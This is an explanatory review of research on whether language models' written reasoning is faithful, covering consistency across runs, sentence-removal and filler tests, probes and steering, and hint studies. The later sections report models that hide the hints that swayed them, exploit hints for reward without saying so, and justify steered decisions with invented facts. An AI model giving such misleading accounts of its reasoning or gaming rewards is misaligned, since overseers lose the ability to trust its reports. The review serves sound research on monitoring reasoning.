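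An Italian experiment shows that a model can write down the deciding fact and still choose the wrong answer. In *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose*, Mensa, Zane and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models the openings of 100 common proverbs and asked them to choose the exact completion from five options. In the main test, the true ending was missing, so the right choice was always the fifth option, "None of the other answers". In the paper's English illustration, the other options for "Actions speak…" are "prouder than swords", "at higher volume compared to speech", "quieter than words" and "when they do". They asked each question three times and took the majority answer.

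Most of the models had learned the proverbs. DeepSeek-R1 chose correctly every time when the true ending was among the options, but only 74% of the time when it was not. Removing the true ending lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 99% to 73% with reasoning and from 94% to 46% without reasoning. Reasoning improved the results on this test, but the models still often chose wrong answers for proverbs they had learned.

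The researchers then read the available reasoning. R1 and Qwen3 repeatedly wrote out the correct ending even on questions they went on to get wrong. In one case, R1 wrote out the Italian version of "all that glitters is not gold", which ends in "luccica", and noted that no option contained that word. The correct answer was therefore "none", but R1 chose "lucida", which it described as close enough and a valid alternative.

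Of Qwen3's 113 wrong answers, 14 contradicted the conclusion of its reasoning, and that conclusion was correct in all 14 cases.

### What an average hides

An average accuracy does not show whether a model gives the same quality of analysis each time. Suppose a model analyses a function carefully on 90% of runs and carelessly on the rest, and that the runs are independent. The probability that it is careful on all ten of ten runs is

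0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

So about two-thirds of sets of ten runs will contain at least one careless analysis. The model would need to be careful on almost 99% of runs to have a 90% chance of being careful on all ten.

The average also conceals where the careless runs fall. These three hypothetical models are all careful on 90% of runs across 100 functions:

| How often the model is careful | Average | All ten runs careful | At least one of ten careful |
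|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of runs on every function | 90% | 35% | Almost 100% |
| Every run on 50 functions, 80% of runs on the other 50 | 90% | 55% | Almost 100% |
| Every run on 90 functions, no run on the other 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A test with one run per function would give all three models about the same score, but they need different remedies. Rerunning the first model will nearly always produce a careful analysis, although someone still has to recognise which run contains it. The third model never analyses ten of the functions carefully, however many times it runs.

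Meincke and colleagues asked each question 25 times, so they could count the questions that a model got right on every trial. A model with a 90% chance of answering a question correctly on each trial would get all 25 right only 7% of the time. The table shows how asking models to think step by step changed their average accuracy and this stricter score.

| Model | Average accuracy | Right on all 25 trials |
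|---|---|---|
| *Without built-in reasoning* | | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +13.5% | Fell significantly |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11.7% | +10.1% |
| GPT-4o | Rose | No significant change |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Rose | −17.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +4.4% (not significant) | Fell significantly |
| *With built-in reasoning* | | |
| o3-mini | +2.9% | No significant change |
| o4-mini | +3.1% | No significant change |
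| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.3% | −13.1% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the largest average gain but answered fewer questions perfectly. Suppose, for example, that without written steps a model answers an easy question correctly on all 25 trials and a hard one on 5. With written steps, it gets the easy question right 24 times and the hard one 15 times. Its average rises from 60% to 78%, but it loses its only perfect score. Meincke and colleagues attribute the pattern to written steps helping with hard questions while introducing occasional errors on easy ones.

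Trained reasoning seems to reduce the share of problems that a model usually gets wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models eight times on every problem in five benchmarks, with reasoning on and off. On average, a model failed more than half of its runs on 37% of problems without reasoning and on 14% with it.

The errors that remained were more alike, however. Althoubi measured this with a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random, are identical:

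C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give the wrong answer a. If six runs are wrong, four answering 12 and two answering 15, then C = (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5) ≈ 0.47. Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.30 to 0.49 for Qwen3-32B on MATH-500. The increase mostly persisted when Althoubi compared only problems that the model often got wrong in both modes, so the reasoning mode failing on different problems does not fully explain it.

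This matters to anyone who runs a model several times and takes the most common answer. The method works best when wrong answers vary and the right one repeats. If the wrong answers also agree, a large majority is weaker evidence. Among problems that models mostly got wrong, the most common answer was still right in 9.8% of cases for reasoning models and 14.4% for others, though this difference could be due to chance. A verdict of "vulnerable" or "safe" is the extreme case, because all wrong verdicts are the same. Reading the explanations can reveal differences that counting the verdicts would miss.

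### Models that set their own effort

A model that sets its own effort, as Claude partly does, should ideally write little for easy questions and more for hard ones.

Models often write more reasoning than they need. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) describes a way to measure the excess. The experimenter divides a finished chain of thought into steps, cuts it off after each one, and has the model answer several times from that point. Any reasoning after the shortest portion that gives the highest accuracy was unnecessary for that answer, and if accuracy is lower by the end of the chain, the extra reasoning did harm. The experimenter can find this point only by testing every cut after the chain is finished, while the model has to decide when to stop as it writes.

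In the proverb experiment, R1 and Qwen3 typically wrote about 700 words on a question that an Italian speaker could answer at a glance, and they sometimes passed 4,000 as they kept reconsidering the same options. OptimalThinkingBench, a benchmark summarised in *Post-Reasoning* (2026), covers 72 subject areas where reasoning helps little or not at all, mostly with simple factual and general-knowledge questions. Reasoning usually helps in areas such as algorithms, geometry, formal logic and strategic games.

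Models can also write too little. With its reasoning switch off, Qwen3-32B could still write steps before answering, and results from Lei and colleagues show when it did so unprompted. On the science and mathematics questions in MMLU, it gave a bare answer 36% of the time and scored 91.3%. On the humanities questions, it gave a bare answer 96% of the time and scored 71.6%. Switching reasoning on raised the humanities score to 77.3% but did not improve the science score, possibly because of the token limit. The gap was larger on StrategyQA, where the model wrote no steps for any question with reasoning off and scored 71.3%, ten points below its score with reasoning on.

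The model seems to have written steps when a question looked like a calculation, rather than when steps would have helped most. This is indirect evidence about commercial models, whose developers may have trained them specifically to adjust their effort. But any model that sets its own effort has to judge how hard a problem is before solving it. In the C function, the faulty check `len > 64` looks as simple as a correct one, with no obvious sign that the model needs to try a negative number.

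## Does the answer depend on the written steps?

Researchers test whether an answer depends on written reasoning by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced most of the tests now in use in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions, then cut its reasoning short, planted mistakes in it, reworded it or replaced it with dots.

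In one multiple-choice question, 30% of an imaginary population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population have at least four. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning and let it continue. The model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. In this case, the answer depended on the altered step.

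How often a planted mistake changed the answer varied widely between tasks. Averaged over the mistake's position, the answer changed roughly half the time on algebra problems but only about 7% of the time on easy school science questions, where the model scored 96% with or without reasoning. Tasks where the answer depended more on the reasoning did not always gain more accuracy from it. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet planted mistakes changed the answer more often than on any other task except algebra. Larger models depended less on their reasoning on most tasks.

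### Removing one sentence at a time

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty tested individual sentences in the reasoning of 16 models, many of them commercial. They asked each model to think step by step and split its response into sentences. They then gave the model the question again with its reasoning, minus one sentence. Step necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changed the answer. They also showed the model each sentence alone, and sufficiency is the share of sentences that were enough to recover the answer. The overall score combines the two:

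score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

Suppose a response has six sentences. Removing either of two sentences changes the answer, and one sentence gives the answer by itself. The score is 2/6 × (1 − 1/6) ≈ 0.28. A score near 1 means that almost every sentence matters and none is enough alone. These are some of the results on GSM8K, the school word problems:

| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency | Score |
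|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 92.5% | 6.7% | 0.86 |
| o4-mini | 87.5% | 1.7% | 0.86 |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 88.7% | 11.1% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.7% | 35.8% | 0.35 |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 15.7% | 83.1% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 80.3% | 0.02 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.4% | 90.9% | 0.001 |

Basu and Chakraborty then compared necessity with the accuracy models gained by writing steps. They call the reasoning "genuine" if it raises accuracy by more than 20 points and more than 20% of its sentences are necessary. If accuracy rises that much but few sentences are necessary, they call it "scaffolding". If neither condition holds, they call it "decoration". Their example of decoration is GPT-5.4 judging whether film reviews are positive, where necessity was 0.1%. For the review "very, very slow", any one of the five sentences it wrote was enough for the model to answer "negative".

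Necessity also depended on the type of problem. For three models with low scores, it was 3–18% on artificial reviews with a single clue, and 28–35% when the review contained conflicting clues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. A sentence is more likely to affect the answer when it holds evidence that the others don't.

Kimi-K2.5 is the main example of scaffolding. It solved 2% of the word problems without written steps and 96% with them, although hardly any single sentence in the steps was necessary. But without steps, Kimi also scored only 3% on the film reviews, and 0% under three stricter prompts, when guessing between "positive" and "negative" would score about 50%. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that Kimi cannot answer without working through the steps. More likely, it often gave no usable answer, in which case the 94-point gain on the word problems exaggerates how much the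 steps helped.

### Is reinforcement learning the difference?

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning is the best predictor of whether a model needs its written steps. This is hard to accept because their reasoning about Grok-4 is circular. They did not know how xAI had trained the model's reasoning mode, so they used its behaviour to class it as a model without reinforcement learning. They then cited its low scores as evidence that models without such training don't need their steps.

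Basu and Chakraborty's two "DeepSeek-R1" models are in fact distilled reasoning models, which had no reinforcement learning of their own. One of them has the highest necessity score in the table. Nemotron-Ultra, which they also class as lacking such training, scores nearly as high.

Some of the low-scoring models probably did have reinforcement learning. Basu and Chakraborty call GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 general-purpose models, but *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) treats all three as reasoning models. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) also lists Kimi-K2.5 as reasoning-trained. If these descriptions are right, there are high and low scores both among models trained with reinforcement learning and among those trained without it. In more controlled comparisons, Han and colleagues and Yu and colleagues also found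 that reinforcement learning often weakened the link between steps and answers.

A separate problem is that blank or unreadable responses may have inflated the o4-mini scores. On film reviews, a single sentence of its reasoning recovered the answer only 1.6% of the time, even though the prompt still contained the review. To score so far below chance with readable answers, the model would have had to reverse its verdict almost every time, which is less likely. Blank or unreadable responses would count as changed answers in the removal test and as failures in the single-sentence test, which would raise the score twice. A mistake in reading answers had a similar effect on Claude Opus, whose necessity score for sorting news by topic fell from 73% to 3.5% after Basu and Chakraborty corrected the program that extracted the answers.

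Hidden reasoning makes the commercial models' scores still harder to interpret. A model such as o4-mini reasons privately before it writes its visible steps, and it can do so again when the test removes a sentence from those steps and asks the question again. A low score could mean that the model had already found the answer in its hidden reasoning, or that it solved the problem again after the sentence was removed. In either case, the hidden reasoning could still have been useful. The visible steps are evidence about the hidden reasoning only if they describe it accurately, and removing sentences cannot test that.

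### Why a sound step can look unnecessary

A step can be part of a careful analysis even if removing it changes nothing. Suppose a model writes three sentences about the C function with the faulty length check:

1. `len` is signed, so a stranger can make it −1.
2. −1 is not greater than 64, so it passes the check.
3. `memcpy` reads −1 as a huge number, so the copy overflows the buffer.

If an experimenter deletes the second sentence, the model can still see the code, and the third sentence implies that −1 reached `memcpy`, so the verdict stays "vulnerable". The model can fill the gap in the same way if the experimenter deletes either of the other sentences instead. Necessity could therefore be zero even for a sound analysis.

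Basu and Chakraborty argue that such redundancy cannot explain the lowest scores. They reason that if a model has k independent routes to an answer, removing one sentence disrupts at most one route, so necessity is at most 1/k. They infer from GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on film reviews that it would need at least 1,000 routes, which would be absurd. But their formula gives 1,000 as the maximum, not the minimum. Two routes are enough to reduce necessity to zero, because deleting a sentence from one leaves the other intact.

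Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, designed a test that allows for redundancy. They slightly change the numbers in a step and measure how much the model's confidence in its original answer moves. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too, so that the model has less to fall back on. The step's score is the average size of the two effects:

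T = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

For example, suppose changing a step lowers confidence from 0.97 to 0.96 when the earlier steps are intact, but from 0.60 to 0.10 when they are not. Then T = ½ × (0.01 + 0.50) = 0.255. A test that changed the step only with the earlier steps intact would have shown an effect of just 0.01.

Many steps still had little influence on the answer. On the MATH benchmark, T was 0.005 or less for about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% of those by Qwen3.6-35B. Some of these steps appeared to check earlier work, like the "aha moment" in R1-Zero's reasoning. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers that came before a correct check, and the model ignored the check and gave a wrong answer. The researchers could also shift the model's internal activity to make it use steps it would otherwise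 have ignored.

The scores seem to identify steps that matter. Zhao and colleagues removed steps from the reasoning of Nemotron3-Super-120B and had the model answer from the rest. Accuracy mostly held up when they removed the lowest-scoring half but fell quickly when they removed high-scoring steps. However, a step can't add much confidence when the model is already nearly certain, so a low score on an easy problem may reflect how easy the problem is. A step with a low score for this reason may still help a reader check the answer.

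### The line that states the answer

Copying can also look like reasoning in tests that corrupt steps. Worked solutions in GSM8K usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave these solutions to the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5-3B, corrupting one third of each at a time by changing numbers and operations. Corrupting the final third cut accuracy from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the beginning or middle did not reduce it. The model seemed to depend heavily on the last steps.

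Garcia then removed only the line that stated the answer and repeated the test. Corrupting the final third now cost 4 points instead of 76, a 19-fold reduction. In another experiment, Garcia varied the steps and the answer line separately. The same model's accuracy was:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted steps | 95% | 2% |

When the model read a finished solution, it mostly repeated the answer line, regardless of the steps. But when Garcia stopped it partway through writing its own solutions, it could rarely give the right answer after one step, so the steps mattered while it was writing them.

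The effect shrank in larger models. When correct steps ended in a wrong answer line, 7-billion-parameter models from three families followed the wrong line in 98–100% of cases. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, did so in 30%, and Qwen 2.5-32B in 1%. When the answer line was removed, corrupting any third of the solution lowered Qwen 2.5-32B's score by at most 2 points. Garcia did not test much larger commercial models, but the trend suggests they are less prone to copying.

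To avoid this confusion, Garcia proposes three controls:

- **Ask the question without any reasoning.** If the model can answer it anyway, its accuracy will survive damage to the steps, and the test will reveal little about them. Qwen 2.5-3B got only 6% right this way, so it did need the solutions.
- **Record where the solution states its answer.** The experimenter can then repeat the test without that statement.
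- **Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately.** A test of the end alone can't distinguish a needed calculation from a copied answer.

Researchers also need to check any replacement text, because it can itself affect the answer. When Garcia replaced the answer line with a sentence about verifying the calculation, a 7-billion-parameter model put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers.

Garcia presents the experiment as a re-run of Lanham and colleagues' method. Unlike Garcia, however, Lanham and colleagues let the model rewrite everything after the planted mistake, including any statement of the answer. The problem applies more directly to tests that leave the rest of the text in place, such as those that remove single sentences. If a remaining sentence states the answer, the model can copy it, and every other sentence will look unnecessary.

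### What happens when the model can keep reasoning

A model that has to answer straight from damaged text has little chance to repair it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) let models continue reasoning after the damage. They used open reasoning models, many of them distilled from R1, and problems that every model had already solved. They interrupted each model's own reasoning at five points and made one of seven changes, such as adding a false mathematical fact, random characters or a passage from Wikipedia. The model then continued from each altered text eight times.

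In most cases, the majority of continuations still reached the right answer. One model was working on a problem about a two-digit number when the researchers inserted a passage about the end of slavery. It wrote "Wait, hold on", noted that the passage was off topic and returned to the number. However, inserted Wikipedia passages made the reasoning more than 50% longer in every model, and nearly eight times as long in the smallest.

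Rewording the reasoning did more consistent harm than false facts or gibberish. A second model rewrote the reasoning so far, keeping its content but removing many expressions of doubt. The original model then continued in the same confident style, usually wrote less, and became less accurate. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that rewording made little difference, but their model wrote only about four sentences per question. In long reasoning, style can affect whether the model checks itself. Adding "Wait" after an unrelated passage raised recovery on logic problems by about 20 points when the passage came early, but helped much less after most other changes.

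von Recum and colleagues also had one model start a problem and another finish it. QwQ-32B, a strong reasoning model, reached the right answer on 97–99% of problems whichever model had started them. The smallest model did so on only 65–68%, even when it took over from QwQ-32B. An answer that survives damage to earlier steps may therefore still depend on written reasoning, because the model can write new steps to replace the damaged ones.

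Small models are more likely to build on a mistake. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partial solutions to school word problems, some of which contained a wrong calculation. The error cut Ministral 3B's accuracy from 80% to 22%. GPT-5.2 lost 7 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost none. Each test had 100 problems, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. In one problem, GPT-4o-mini carried the false sum 42 + 14 = 54 through to its answer. In another, Gemini 3 Flash labelled a similar error a typo and corrected it. Mistral Large used the right figure without identifying the wrong one, so a reader might not notice the correction.

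Leaving out steps lowered the models' scores by only 2 points on average. Larger models could usually work out the missing steps, which is another reason to expect that their answers to easy mathematics problems depend little on the written steps.

Tests like these could mislead if models answered differently because they noticed that someone had edited their reasoning. Napa and colleagues warned four open reasoning models that their reasoning might contain changes and asked whether it did. The models usually did little better than guessing, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning. When told that one step was missing, they could almost never locate the gap. Suspicion of tampering is therefore unlikely to explain the results of removal tests on these models. The models may still fill in a missing step without noticing that it is gone.

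### Irrelevant traces and rows of dots

Written steps might also help for reasons unrelated to their meaning. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (*Beyond Semantics*, 2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a search program's log of the squares it had examined, and the solution. For some models, the researchers swapped the logs between mazes, so each log had nothing to do with the maze it was paired with.

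The models trained on swapped logs did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and better on unfamiliar types of maze. Reinforcement learning then made the solutions more accurate without making the logs more valid. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, argues that calling such text thinking is dangerous because it confuses people about how models work. The maze results show that text can improve answers without making sense as reasoning. But these models had only half a billion parameters and were trained only on mazes. Large language models have learned what ordinary words and numbers mean in context, and changing the numbers in their written steps often changes their answers.

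Irrelevant text can help because it lets the model do more computation before it answers. A language model passes each token through a fixed series of stages called layers. At each layer, it can use what the lower layers worked out for earlier tokens. If a question requires the model to add two numbers it has to recall, and extra dots follow the question, the model could recall one number while processing one dot and the other while processing another, then add them when it answers. Dots before the question can't help in this way, because the model processes them without access to the question.

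Dots let the model do more calculations in parallel, but not a longer sequence of calculations that depend on each other. Unlike a written intermediate result, a dot doesn't record anything the next calculation can use, so the whole sequence must still fit within a single pass through the layers.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that dots did not improve accuracy. But in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau and colleagues showed that models could learn to use dots in place of written steps with suitable training. When the training also included steps tailored to each problem, dots did not help on the longer problems.

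Newer models can benefit from filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* reports that 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on adding two recalled facts from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting to 50 raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. On a puzzle about the positions of letters, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70%. Filler before the question did not help. The paper also found the effect in Kimi K2.5 and cites similar reports for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4. These gains are much smaller than Qwen3-32B's gain from meaningful steps on school word problems, although the tasks differ.

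An experimenter can separate the value of extra room from the value of the content by replacing the reasoning with irrelevant reasoning of the same length. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, call the resulting measure "substantivity". If p is the probability of the model's answer after its own reasoning, and p′ is the probability after the irrelevant text, then

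substantivity = (log p − log p′) / −(log p + log p′)

A score near zero means irrelevant text works equally well. If p is 0.9 and p′ is 0.1, the score is 0.91, which suggests that the content matters a lot. But if p is 0.999 and p′ is 0.99, the score is still 0.82, even though the model is almost certain of its answer either way. Both probabilities are therefore worth reporting alongside the score.

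## Has the model decided before it reasons, and does it say what decided it?

Editing a model's written steps can show whether the answer depends on them, but not when the model settled on that answer or whether something the text never mentions caused it. Researchers study the timing by asking for the answer early or trying to read it from the model's internal activity. They study unmentioned causes by putting one in the question and checking whether the model reports it.

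### Reading the answer early

Early answering is the simpler method. An experimenter cuts the reasoning off partway, adds a phrase such as "The answer is" and sees how the model completes it. Doing this after every step shows how the answer develops. If a model would answer B before any reasoning and C after each of its five steps, the first step changed its answer and the other four did not. The experimenter can also record the probability of each option, which may rise or fall while the most likely option stays the same.

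A probe predicts a model's answer without interrupting the model. As the model processes text, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers record the activations at one point for many questions and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the model's eventual answers from them. They then test the probe on new questions and often report its AUC, the probability that it scores a random "yes" case higher than a random "no" case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

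A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the coming answer, but the model may not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers can steer the model, which means adding numbers to its activations so that they resemble those that usually precede the other answer. If the answer changes, and an equally large change in an unrelated direction has less effect, the model probably uses the information in deciding.

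### How often does reasoning change the first answer?

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, compared the answers of eight open models before and after reasoning, on questions of common sense, analysis and science. Reasoning changed the first answer in 25% of cases for instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests but not to reason at length. The figure was 24% for reasoning-trained models and 65% for distilled ones. When reasoning-trained models changed an answer, they were more likely than instruction-tuned models to correct a mistake.

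The 65% does not mean that the distilled models reasoned best, since the instruction-tuned models often ended up about as accurate. The distilled models were less certain at the start, so part of the difference probably comes from poor first guesses. Their confidence in the final answer often jumped near the end of the reasoning, frequently at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the models needed the whole chain of thought. But the last step may also state the answer, and Garcia's experiments showed that small models tend to copy such a line.

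The two low figures are partly due to the choice of questions. The team mostly used tasks on which Sprague and colleagues had found that written steps helped little, so the reasoning had less to change.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of tasks in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. They used early answering after every sentence of reasoning in four Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same from before the first sentence to the end.

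| Task | Questions on which the answer never changed |
|---|---|
| Choosing one of several software tools | 87–99% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 50–68% |
| Mathematics with a numerical answer | 8–31% |

Averaged over the tasks, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions, and it wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. Datta and colleagues also trained a probe to predict when the answer would no longer change. Stopping at that point saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. However, the results differed greatly between tasks. When the model had to choose a tool, it almost always settled on its choice immediately, but when the answer was a number, it usually had to work it out.

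### Recall questions and hard science questions

Larger models show a similar division. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested the full DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions from a corrected version of MMLU, which mostly requires recall, and from GPQA Diamond, which covers PhD-level science. At each point in the reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer with a probe and with early answering. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified which answer, if any, the written reasoning had reached so far.

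On the recall questions, the probe and early answering were accurate almost from the start, while the reader could identify the answer only later. On the science questions, all three methods started much lower and improved together.

Boppana and colleagues measured the gap by plotting each method's accuracy against position in the reasoning and comparing the slopes. A difference near zero means that the answer became clear in the text at about the same rate as it became readable inside the model. A large difference means that the probe could detect the answer before a reader of the text could.

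| Model | Recall questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

R1's gap almost vanished on the harder questions, but GPT-OSS-120B's only fell by about half.

The researchers call reasoning performative when the model is already confident but writes as if it were undecided. In one example, R1 had to choose the meaning of the term "New World Order" from four options. The probe gave R1's eventual answer more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all the options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

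Part of the gap comes from the comparison's setup. The team let the reader withhold an answer when the text did not yet support one, which discouraged the reader from solving the question itself. The probe had no such restriction. The gap therefore shows that the text did not reveal what the model was leaning towards, but it doesn't show that the text had no effect.

Reasoning-trained models often write "wait" or reconsider an earlier step. Boppana and colleagues also tested whether these moments reflect real uncertainty, using R1's answers to 522 recall questions. The 215 answers in which the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout had 2.0 reconsiderations, realisations or backtracks per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. Boppana and colleagues write in their abstract that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but a roughly twofold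 difference doesn't support a claim that strong.

The timing was also inconsistent. On the recall questions, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times. The pattern did not hold on the science questions, and in GPT-OSS-120B words like "wait" tended to come before the shift. "Wait" is therefore some evidence that a model is uncertain about the question, but not reliable evidence that it has just changed its mind.

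### Steering the decision

A model working as an agent often has to decide whether to use a tool, such as a search engine or a calendar. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict this decision in two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The probes had an AUC above 0.9 on both benchmarks tested, before the models had written their first token of reasoning.

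The team then steered the models towards or away from using a tool. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and which way the models were steered. Steering along an unrelated direction reversed none.

In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model wrote that it could not play music. With steering, it still wrote that the request was about playing music, not volume, but concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100.

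Two other models compared the reasoning with and without steering. On one benchmark, they agreed on how to classify 58 of the cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B use a tool. They classified 53 of these as cases where Qwen3-4B had justified its decision with invented facts, settings or user intentions. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen an argument for using the tool, but no sign that steering had caused the decision.

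Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found similar behaviour in five small instruction-tuned models answering yes-or-no questions. Probes could predict the answer before the reasoning began, with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks. The probes did worst on logical deduction, at 0.69 to 0.88, where written steps generally improved accuracy most.

Steering reversed many of these answers, and the reasoning changed in two main ways. Sometimes the model supported the new answer with an invented fact, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. At other times it stated the facts correctly but drew a conclusion that contradicted them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

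The results differed for GPT-OSS-20B, the only reasoning-trained model in the study. Its probes were considerably weaker on three of the four tasks, and steering had almost no effect on any task. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning-trained models work out more of the answer in the text itself. But this suggestion rests on one model and one steering method, and Esakkiraja and colleagues successfully steered two reasoning models. The type of decision may explain the difference, since the models tested by Datta and colleagues also hardly ever changed their choice of tool.

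### Does an early leaning make the reasoning idle?

An early leaning can be wrong, and later reasoning can overturn it. In an example from Boppana and colleagues, R1 was asked what a line of Python 3 code outputs. It first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. Stopping the reasoning at that point would have given the wrong answer. At step 38, the model considered how the two versions differ and switched to the correct one.

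The experiments by Cox and colleagues also show that a model can change an answer that was predictable before it reasoned. One task was to say whether a sentence contained an anachronism, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima. The probes predicted the answers almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.988 for every model. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed only 2–14% of the answers, so the models rarely needed it. But when the researchers substituted reasoning that implied the opposite answer, the models changed 52–78% of their answers.

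The reversed decisions under steering don't show that the model's initial state alone determined the outcome. Esakkiraja and colleagues derived the steering vector from activations recorded before the reasoning, but they kept applying it while the model wrote. At the strongest setting, steering made Qwen3-4B use a tool in 62% of cases on one benchmark when it reasoned first and in 29% when it did not. If the reasoning had no effect on the decision, the two figures should have been closer. The reasoning may have carried some of the steering's effect to the decision, although the longer text also gave the steering more tokens to act on.

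Reasoning can be useful even when the answer stays the same. A model whose initial answer for the repaired C function is "safe" could test a length of −1, find that the new check rejects it and keep its answer. Early answering would show no change, even though the model had ruled out a serious possibility. QwQ-32B, a reasoning-trained model studied by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, often became more or less confident during its reasoning without changing its answer, which would fit this kind of checking.

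Still, when a model is confident in an answer from the start and never changes it, a reader has little reason to trust the explanation. If R1 is over 90% sure before it starts reasoning, the text that follows may be a check on the answer, a defence of it or a habit, and it will look much the same in each case. The evidence for real analysis is strongest on problems where the answer becomes readable only as the steps proceed, such as calculations and hard science questions, and weakest for quick classifications such as choosing a tool. A verdict of "vulnerable" or "harmful" could belong to either group, depending on whether the model works through the problem or recognises a familiar pattern.

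### Influences the model does not report

A model's explanation can also leave out what led to its answer. Turpin and colleagues introduced a way to test this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added misleading features to prompts, such as a suggested answer or a pattern in the position of the correct options. These features changed the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention them.

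Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning-trained models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used questions from MMLU and GPQA and six kinds of hint. The test has four stages:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a particular option.
3. The researchers keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
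4. They count how many of these chains of thought acknowledge the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, among answers that switched when the model was given a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. In a separate experiment, a model that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

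Young ran a similar test on 12 open reasoning models and 498 questions. In one version, the prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured an option. Others said that the model had chosen it before, or that someone had obtained it from the answer key without permission. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain of thought had relied on the hint openly. A second method searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to three other models. These are some of the rates:

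| Model | Phrase search and three judges | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

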